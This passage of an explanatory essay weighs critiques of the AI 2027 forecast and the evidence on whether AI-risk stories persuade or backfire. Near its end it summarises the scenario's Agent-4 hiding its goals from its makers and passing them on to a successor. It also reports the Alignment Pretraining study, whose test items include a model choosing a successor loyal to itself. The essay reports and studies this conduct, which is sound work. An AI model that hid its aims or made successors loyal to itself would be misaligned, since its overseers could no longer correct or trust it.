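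Marcus also objects that *AI 2027* considers no alternatives. Its two endings share the same history up to October 2027, so the reader never sees a future in which the intelligence explosion fails to start. He found the uncertainty in an appendix, where only one of three forecasts gave even a 50% chance of a superhuman programmer by 2027. The AI Futures Project later addressed part of this objection in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). In that scenario, OpenBrain has two rivals only a month behind it, which is closer to how the industry looked by then.

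### Four chances in 100 billion

To show how unlikely the scenario is, Marcus supposes that it needs eight things to happen and gives each a 5% chance, which he considers generous. He assumes for simplicity that they are independent and multiplies the probabilities to get about 4 in 100 billion, which he says is far lower than his chance of being hit by an asteroid.

The multiplication is right, but the result depends almost entirely on his 5% figure, which he doesn't derive from anything. He also doesn't list all eight conditions. At 50% for each condition, the same calculation gives 1 in 256, and at 80% it gives about 17%.

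The steps are also not independent. A company with superhuman programmers is much more likely to build a superhuman researcher than a company without them. Suppose that the first step has Marcus's 5% chance, but that each of the other seven has an 80% chance once the one before it has happened. The chance of all eight is then 0.05 × 0.8⁷, or about 1%, which is roughly 270 million times his figure. These numbers are invented, as his are. Marcus also writes that if one step comes late, the whole timeline moves back, but his calculation counts a delay as a failure.

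Even if done correctly, Marcus's calculation would be little help in judging the danger, because it estimates the chance of one exact story, in which domesticated human-like creatures have replaced people within a decade. Humanity could lose control of AI without those creatures, the stolen model or the 6–4 vote, and the total risk is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways it could happen. The same method would also give a probability close to zero for a detailed story in which everything goes well.

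His argument is stronger when he mentions Linda, a character in an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. After reading a description of her, most people thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible. Added details can make *AI 2027* more convincing in the same way.

### The most likely year and the middle one

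*AI 2027* tells a fast story, as its authors acknowledge. When it was published, 2027 was their modal forecast, the single most likely year. Their median forecasts, the dates by which the event was as likely as not to have happened, were somewhat later. The AI Futures Project gives one reason for the gap. Suppose a stock market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30% chance of slowing AI down. None of them belongs in a story made up of the likeliest events. But if they are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so at least one will probably happen. This is a good response to the charge that *AI 2027* treated its date as certain. It also concedes some of Marcus's point, since a story that picks the likeliest event at every turn leaves out delays that are likely overall. Many readers probably took the title as a prediction,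 and the website had no note at the top about the difference until November 2025.

Other critics disputed the speed of the takeoff. Steve Newman objected that AI 2027 has AI getting through about a century of ordinary research in a year or so, which is possible only if every part of the work speeds up. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, if a tenth of a job can't go any faster, the whole job can't go more than ten times faster. Its authors endorsed a reply from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argued that an AI that beats the best human researchers at everything by definition leaves no task that only people can do, so the real limit would be computing power for experiments. Greenblatt thought this limit might matter a lot, but that choosing experiments much better could make the same computers over 100 times more useful. Nobody has measured that gain, and the scenario's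 pace from Agent-4 onward depends on it.

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, criticized the forecast behind AI 2027's date and set the story aside. The forecast uses a measure from the evaluator METR called the "time horizon", which is the length of the tasks an AI can complete, measured by how long a person would take. In early 2025, AI could complete 15-minute tasks with 80% reliability. AI 2027 gave about 40% weight to a curve on which the horizon first doubles in 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The doubling times add up to 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 and so on, which never exceeds 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years wherever it starts, even if AI could initially complete only tasks that take a nanosecond.

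Another critic, Peter Johnson, had made a similar point and joked that the model would predict human-level AI within a few years from "a sloth with an abacus". The forecasters conceded that this part of the model was "quick-and-dirty", but said that the trend wouldn't apply to a sloth and that they had relied more on a second method. That doesn't fully answer titotal, who also drew two curves that fit METR's data about equally well. By 2030, the horizon is infinite on one curve and only a few months on the other. If the data don't favor either curve, the forecast mostly reflects the forecasters' existing beliefs about AI. This criticism is more serious than Marcus's sum because it concerns the evidence that was supposed to set *AI 2027* apart from fiction.

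### Checking the dates

*AI 2027* invited people to bet against its forecasts, and Diego Basch bet $100 that no AI would reach its superhuman-programmer milestone by the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, also graded it themselves. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found in February that measurable progress had gone about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and they revised this to about 75% in July. One clear miss was SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes problems in real software. The scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The forecast for OpenAI's annualized revenue was closer, at $18 billion compared with an actual figure of about $20 billion.

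METR's time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of AI 2027's original model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve AI 2027 showed the public. titotal pointed out in 2025 that the model did not produce this curve. The AI 2027 team is not a neutral judge of its own work, but it published every numerical prediction along with the result of each.

Marcus also predicted that AI agents would probably be demos in need of debugging "for years". *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was bringing in over $2.5 billion a year by February 2026. Marcus was closer about research, where AI was helping less at the end of 2025 than *AI 2027* had predicted.

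Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts first moved later and then moved earlier again. By the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032, compared with March 2027 in the story. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. In April, after coding agents had improved faster than they expected, the two moved their medians to mid-2028 and mid-2030. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives medians of November 2027 and January 2030, and estimates that events were moving 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. Lifland was still very unsure, giving a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive before June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

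After Anthropic gave it access to internal data, METR estimated in November 2026 that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from this that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, a level that their scenario reaches five months later. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had implied a less than 4% chance of this. They now expect an AI in 2027 that could replace all of a company's human researchers, and see a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028. This is compatible with the lower grades because those average many measures, such as test scores and revenue, while the new figure covers one effect at one company.

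Karthik Tadepalli largely accepted METR's findings at first, then changed his mind. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that Anthropic probably gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments as AI made them more productive, so the extra computing power explains part of the speed-up. He also doubts the polls in which Anthropic's researchers said AI made them up to 12 times faster, which he and others had used to show that AI could explain the whole speed-up. Even a sevenfold gain would imply that Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade for its latest models, the typical answer implied a gain of only about 1.3 times.

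Tadepalli's other main point is that the report is about AI that automates AI research and contains no evidence that such an AI would soon surpass people at everything else, where good data may be much harder to collect. This objection would hold even if METR were exactly right. Mowshowitz (2026) takes a middle position in *Quickly, There's No Time*, putting the chance of an automated researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In a discussion hosted by Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo gave a better than even chance that AI more competent than any human expert would arrive before 2029, while Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind put the chance at about 20%.

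So far, events have tested only how fast AI 2027 expects AI to progress. In the scenario, Agent-2 has not yet appeared by December 2026, and the claims about takeover depend on whether a much later AI like Agent-4 would form its own goals, hide them from its makers and pass them on to its successor. Faster research brings that test closer but doesn't show how it will turn out. A quiet 2027 wouldn't settle it either, because AI 2027 allows that the events of that year could happen up to five times more slowly. Some readers also doubt the details. Wei Dai asked why Agent-4, once caught, lets people lock its shared memory without resisting. Kokotajlo called this a good objection and suggested that Agent-4 might be brilliant at research but poor at office politics, or that the slowdown ending might be less plausible than the other one.

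### From forecast to plan

On July 9, 2026 the group released a second big scenario. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes what they think should happen, not what they think will. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing, and they delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Companies have to make all their AI research public, so dozens of them around the world catch up with the leaders, and each country can see what the others are doing.

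The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2040* as a story because it thinks most policy proposals prove unworkable when somebody tries to write down, step by step, how they would succeed. *AI 2040* calls this exercise "scenario scrutiny". Because the story is a way of testing a plan, readers can't grade it as they graded *AI 2027*. *AI 2040* doesn't predict that the two countries will sign a deal in 2029, so it won't have been wrong if they don't. It does predict what would follow from the deal, but nobody can check those predictions unless governments adopt something like it.

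Critics can still ask whether the steps are plausible. In 2022 Kokotajlo worried that FLI's contestants would get their happy endings by assuming good luck, and his own plan depends on two rival governments agreeing just in time. One reader of the launch post asked why a government frightened enough to make that deal would leave superintelligence in private hands instead of seizing the companies. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is worth recommending what would be good even if the audience probably won't listen. In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) asks others to write rival plans in the same detail, since a plan that nobody has worked through even once is more likely to contain hidden contradictions.

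## Do such stories persuade, or do they backfire?

Whether *AI 2027* changes readers' minds depends little on whether it turns out to be accurate. Psychologists use the term narrative persuasion for cases where a story, rather than a stated argument, changes someone's beliefs or attitudes. Advocates who write fiction about AI are mostly counting on this. Some of their critics agree that the stories have an effect, but think they have the wrong effect on the public, on politics or even on AI systems. A story backfires when its effect is the opposite of what the storyteller wanted.

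### How stories persuade, and how much

People who notice that someone is trying to persuade them tend to think of exceptions and rebuttals. The usual theory is that they do this less when a story absorbs them, because they are following the plot instead of judging a claim. Marcus made a similar complaint about the scene changes in *AI 2027*. According to *Effects of rhetorical devices on audience responses with online videos*, absorbed people also experience the events as realistic and react with stronger emotions, although some researchers have found no effect, or the reverse.

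*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) combined 77 experiments on films, television and radio, with 24,380 participants. People who followed a story moved toward its message by about 0.24 standard deviations, compared with people who saw or heard nothing, or something unrelated. An average person would end up closer to the message than about 59% of people who hadn't followed the story. The effect was a little larger on beliefs, at 0.32, and a little smaller on behavior, at 0.21.

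This is a respectable effect, but it averaged 0.32 in laboratory experiments and only 0.11 in field experiments, which is too small to distinguish from zero. People who come across *Slaughterbots* online are more like the field participants. On average, the effects lasted for weeks or months, though they usually faded in studies that measured the same people more than once. Much of what AI safety advocates want is for people to consider the issue more important. Rahmani and colleagues found only four studies of whether stories have this effect, and the result was unclear.

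It is also unclear whether a story persuades better than a plain message with the same content. In 14 direct comparisons, stories were more persuasive by 0.23 standard deviations, but plausible values ranged from −0.13 to 0.60. The main advantage of stories may be that people choose to watch them, but this is a guess, because none of the experiments that compared the two kinds of message let people decide whether to watch.

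Older reviews also found modest effects. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, report correlations of 0.17 between seeing a story and holding beliefs that match it, and 0.19 for attitudes. Such correlations account for only 3 or 4% of the differences between people. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, a review of 25 studies, gives a correlation of 0.063, and finds a significant effect for audio and video but none for print. The print result is discouraging for Gwern's story and *AI 2027*, which people mainly read. Health stories are very different from stories about superintelligence, but so are most of the other stories that researchers have tested. Conspiracy fiction is one of the closer cases, and Nera, Pantazi and Klein (2018), in *These Are Just Stories, Mulder*, found that it did not persuade its audience.

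### The Day After

Over 80 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear war, when ABC broadcast it in November 1983. People who want to warn the public about AI often treat the film as a precedent. For instance, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the films that succeeded in mobilizing the public.

Surveys from the time give that claim little support. For *Before and after the day after* (1986), Crossen, Smith and colleagues telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening of the broadcast, some before it and some after. They also tracked messages to the White House, Congress, the network and antinuclear groups. The film did not change people's views of nuclear war or of American armaments, and no new antinuclear movement followed. It unexpectedly helped President Reagan, whose arms buildup the antinuclear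 movement opposed. People seem to have rallied around him, as they often do around a president in a crisis.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, also asked about feelings and intentions, and found more changes. They surveyed households two weeks before the film aired and again afterwards. In the second survey, people thought about nuclear war more, but they felt less able to do anything about it, thought they were less likely to survive one and had less wish to survive. Even so, they were more likely to say they would take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film. Many of the changes also appeared among people who hadn't watched. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the publicity around the film, but other news from those weeks could have contributed.

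The long-term trend doesn't suggest a turning point either. Powell notes in a University of Chicago master's thesis that Americans' expectation of a nuclear war peaked in 1982 and was already falling when the film came out.

A defender of the film could argue that its effect on Reagan mattered more than its effect on the other 80 million viewers, but nobody can know what he would have done without it. He wrote in his memoirs that it "left me greatly depressed", but he still went ahead with placing new missiles in Europe. Nobody can know what Vice President Vance would have done without *AI 2027* either.

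### Experiments on AI risk

Ward and colleagues used short stories in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, while most researchers who study how people react to warnings about AI have used articles or headlines. They gave 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia a story about a risk such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or AI-designed chemical weapons. Each story had one version about a single victim and another that described the scale of the problem with statistics. Concern rose after both versions, but it rose only 0.06 points more on their scale after the single-victim version.

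According to both the study's main text and its statistical analysis, readers found the single victims more vivid, and that vividness explains nearly all of the difference in concern. One chart caption lists the single-victim stories as less vivid, but this is probably a mistake. The most compelling story was about an invented future victim of a nerve agent, whereas the others came from news reports. This is encouraging for advocates, who usually have to invent their victims, but a person dying from a nerve agent is much easier to picture than the end of humanity.

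An Oxford master's student who posted her results under the name Johanna compared the effects of fear and hope, using articles instead of stories. She divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three read a fearful, hopeful or mixed version of an article about how AI could cause a catastrophe, and the fourth read nothing. The fearful version raised people's estimate of the risk the most. Among its readers, 9% called the risk of an existential catastrophe extremely high, compared with 2% of those who read nothing. It also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most.

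Support for a federal AI regulator was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences among the three articles were not statistically significant, so the safe conclusion is that each of them raised support. A summary posted with the study nevertheless presents the hopeful article's lead as a finding. People who felt more fear were also more likely to favor regulation, and the hopeful article may have made up for its gentler tone by convincing readers that regulation would work. The study therefore gives some support to FLI's change from a frightening film to a contest for hopeful futures, but only as a way to win backing for policies. Johanna tested a single article for each tone, so other differences between the articles could explain part of the result. She also warned readers that she had measured too many things.

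Hou, Hao and colleagues also used articles in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). The 97 Americans who read three published warnings about catastrophic AI risks shifted their views substantially within a single session. Another 718 read neutral explanations of AI, and it made little or no difference whether these described AI as something that thinks and decides. Humanlike language doesn't seem to be enough to change readers' opinions, at least in one sitting, though Marcus had objected that the AIs in *AI 2027* become more and more like people.

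Much weaker evidence comes from a book event at Harvard in March 2026, where Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) matched before-and-after answers from 89 of about 180 audience members. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. There was no control group, one of the two researchers was the speaker, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Listeners may also have felt some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Newcomers' views changed most, with nine of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject raising their estimates. None of the ten self-described experts raised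 theirs, and two lowered them.

The best evidence on the effect of killer robot stories is a survey experiment by the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, who describe it in Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons and about which science fiction films and series they had seen. Half answered the science fiction questions first, so that killer robots would be fresh in their minds. This made no overall difference to their views on the weapons, and neither did calling the weapons "killer robots". Carpenter had reported earlier that the label didn't increase opposition, and concluded that campaigners were expressing a fear people already had.

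Heavy science fiction viewers opposed autonomous weapons more than other people did, and more strongly still if they had answered the film questions first. They chose to watch those films, so something else could explain both their tastes and their opinions. The effect of the question order is better evidence because Young and Carpenter controlled the order, but it appeared only in this small group. Russell had worried that *Terminator* pictures gave the public the wrong idea about autonomous weapons. If Young and Carpenter are right, the pictures had little effect on most people's opinions in either direction.

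Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of how *Slaughterbots*, *Universal Paperclips* or *AI 2027* affects an audience. A test of the film would be cheap. Researchers could show it to half of a sample, show the other half an unrelated film of the same length, and a month later ask both groups about a treaty. The game would be harder to test, because few people would play for six hours on request, and those who stopped early would not reach the release of the HypnoDrones.

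Advocates sometimes rely instead on personal testimony from people who say that a story drew them into AI safety. These accounts may well be true, but they are evidence about recruits, not the public, because people who were bored by the same story don't join the field and write about it. Trippenbach et al. make a similar point, writing that warnings of mortal danger moved their own colleagues to act, and that these colleagues find it hard to believe that most people react differently.

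Recruits can matter a lot in a small field, though. If one in 100,000 of the 70 million views of *Slaughterbots* had led someone to work on the problem, the film would have produced 700 recruits, and a poll of 1,000 people would almost certainly have missed them all. The experiments measure averages, so they can't rule out such an effect.

### Distraction from present harms

The most common complaint about doom stories is that they draw attention away from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. A 2023 editorial in Nature made this complaint, calling such narratives "fearmongering" and "not constructive" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*). One expert interviewed in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* blames good storytelling in particular. This expert says that Bostrom's and Tegmark's books contain "wonderful stories", which make superintelligence easy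 to talk about without showing that it is the greatest risk.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about either existential risks, present harms or benefits of AI, while a control group read none. The headlines about existential risks made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people still considered more likely than a catastrophe.

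The only hint of distraction came in the second experiment, where people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi then ran a larger third experiment, and the drop did not reappear.

This is good evidence against the claim that doom headlines make ordinary people care less about bias or deepfakes, but it doesn't cover everything critics mean by distraction. Survey participants can report more worry about every problem at once, while a legislature has limited time and a foundation has limited money. Headlines are also much less absorbing than films, so the result may not apply to films. To revive the complaint, critics would have to show that officials or funders have dropped one problem for the other.

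### Failure to mobilize

Extinction may also be a poor subject for a campaign. Trippenbach and colleagues, some of whom work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion about AI, give three psychological reasons: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and care most about what they can relate to their own lives. They think readers without a feel for exponential growth find the pace of *AI 2027* unrealistic and dismiss it. Lantz had hoped his game would give players a feel for such growth.

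They tested short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, but did not test either work. They wrote three messages on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, people saw four of the 18 messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about extinction came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Vivid wording didn't always help. One of the least successful messages was a very short story about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real.

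This method shows which messages people prefer, so one has to come last even if they all work. It can't show that warnings about extinction don't persuade people, and Johanna's fearful article did raise support for a pause compared with no article. So a warning about extinction probably works better than no warning, but less well than one about jobs. Neither study measured whether anyone later signed a petition or called a representative.

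*The Day After* is an awkward case for their theory, since nuclear war is also deadly and hard to imagine. They answer that in 1983 many people still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War and could relate the film to that experience. This is a reasonable explanation for why the film would succeed, but the telephone surveys mostly didn't show that it did. The household survey fits their theory only in part, because people felt more helpless after the film, as the theory suggests, but were also readier to act.

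### Advertising and the arms race

Marcus worries more about politicians and investors. He argues that scenarios such as *AI 2027* advertise the AI companies and feed the rivalry between the United States and China. This is plausible, because an investor who believes that a company like OpenBrain is two years from superintelligence may want to own part of it, and an official who reads that China is two months behind may want to go faster.

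No experiment has tested whether such stories encourage a race to build AI. The timing is little help, because investment in AI was growing quickly and the United States was already restricting chip exports to China before *AI 2027* came out. *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* both argue against racing, but readers don't always take from a story what its authors intended. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) describes *AI 2027* as asserting that superintelligence will "almost certainly" destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. That description omits the hopeful ending and the authors' later median dates. If an academic critic can read the scenario this way, a busy official could read it as proof that the race has already started.

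The best precedent for Marcus's worry is again *The Day After*. Many viewers took it as an argument against the arms race, and conservatives attacked it for that reason. Yet Secretary of State George Shultz appeared on ABC immediately after the broadcast to say that avoiding nuclear war was the whole purpose of the government's policy, and the survey that evening found that the film had helped Reagan. One film from 1983 can't show what effect *AI 2027* had, but it shows that a government can use a frightening story to defend the policy the story was meant to criticize.

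### Stories in the training data

In Gwern's story, an AI gets the idea of taking over the world from a web page about Clippy. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler version of this scenario on real language models in *Alignment Pretraining*. These models first learn to predict an enormous amount of text. If most of the text about AI describes machines that lie and seize power, a model told it is an AI assistant may predict that it would do the same.

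The researchers compared four small models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. One learned from ordinary web text and another from the same text with nearly all discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus artificial documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One of these models got documents that showed AIs behaving badly in dangerous situations, and the other got documents that showed them behaving well. The documents included science fiction passages and film plots, but also research papers and news articles.

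The models then answered 4,174 questions, each offering one aligned and one misaligned action. Another AI had written the questions from texts on AI safety, including *AI 2027*. In one, the model must design its own successor and choose whether the successor will be loyal to the developers or to the model itself, the same choice Agent-4 faces. The added documents covered situations like those in the questions based on articles, but Tice and colleagues wrote none for the questions based on textbooks. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

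| Training text | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI from the training data made models behave better, so what people write about AI seems to affect them. But the filter removed technical papers and ordinary news as well as stories about evil robots, so the result doesn't show how much of the harm comes from fiction. Adding examples of AI behaving badly had a limited effect. It raised the models' misbehavior score by six points on questions that resembled the added documents and didn't raise it on other questions. A model that chose at random would score 50%.

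Companies also train their models further before release to make them helpful and safe. When Tice and colleagues did this, the model trained on extra bad examples chose the misaligned action less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Possibly it had learned to recognize bad behavior, which made the behavior easier to train away. But some other ways of adding the documents made models worse even after this training, so the material can do harm, depending on how and when it is used in training.

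The good examples had a much larger effect, and it lasted through the further training. Afterward, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. This supports the reader of Gwern's story who wanted to flood the internet with friendlier ones. It doesn't settle whether an AI pursuing reward would ignore such stories, because these models learned mainly by imitating text rather than by earning rewards over long tasks.

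The winning worlds from FLI's contest would probably not have the same effect. Few of the entries seem to have dealt with controlling AI, whereas the documents in the experiment described an AI in a specific dangerous situation, what it chose and why it rejected the alternative. The experiment also used nearly 15 million documents, good and bad, far more than human authors could write. AI developers can generate such documents themselves, and adding them late in training gives most of the benefit, so this is easier than asking novelists to stop writing about evil machines.
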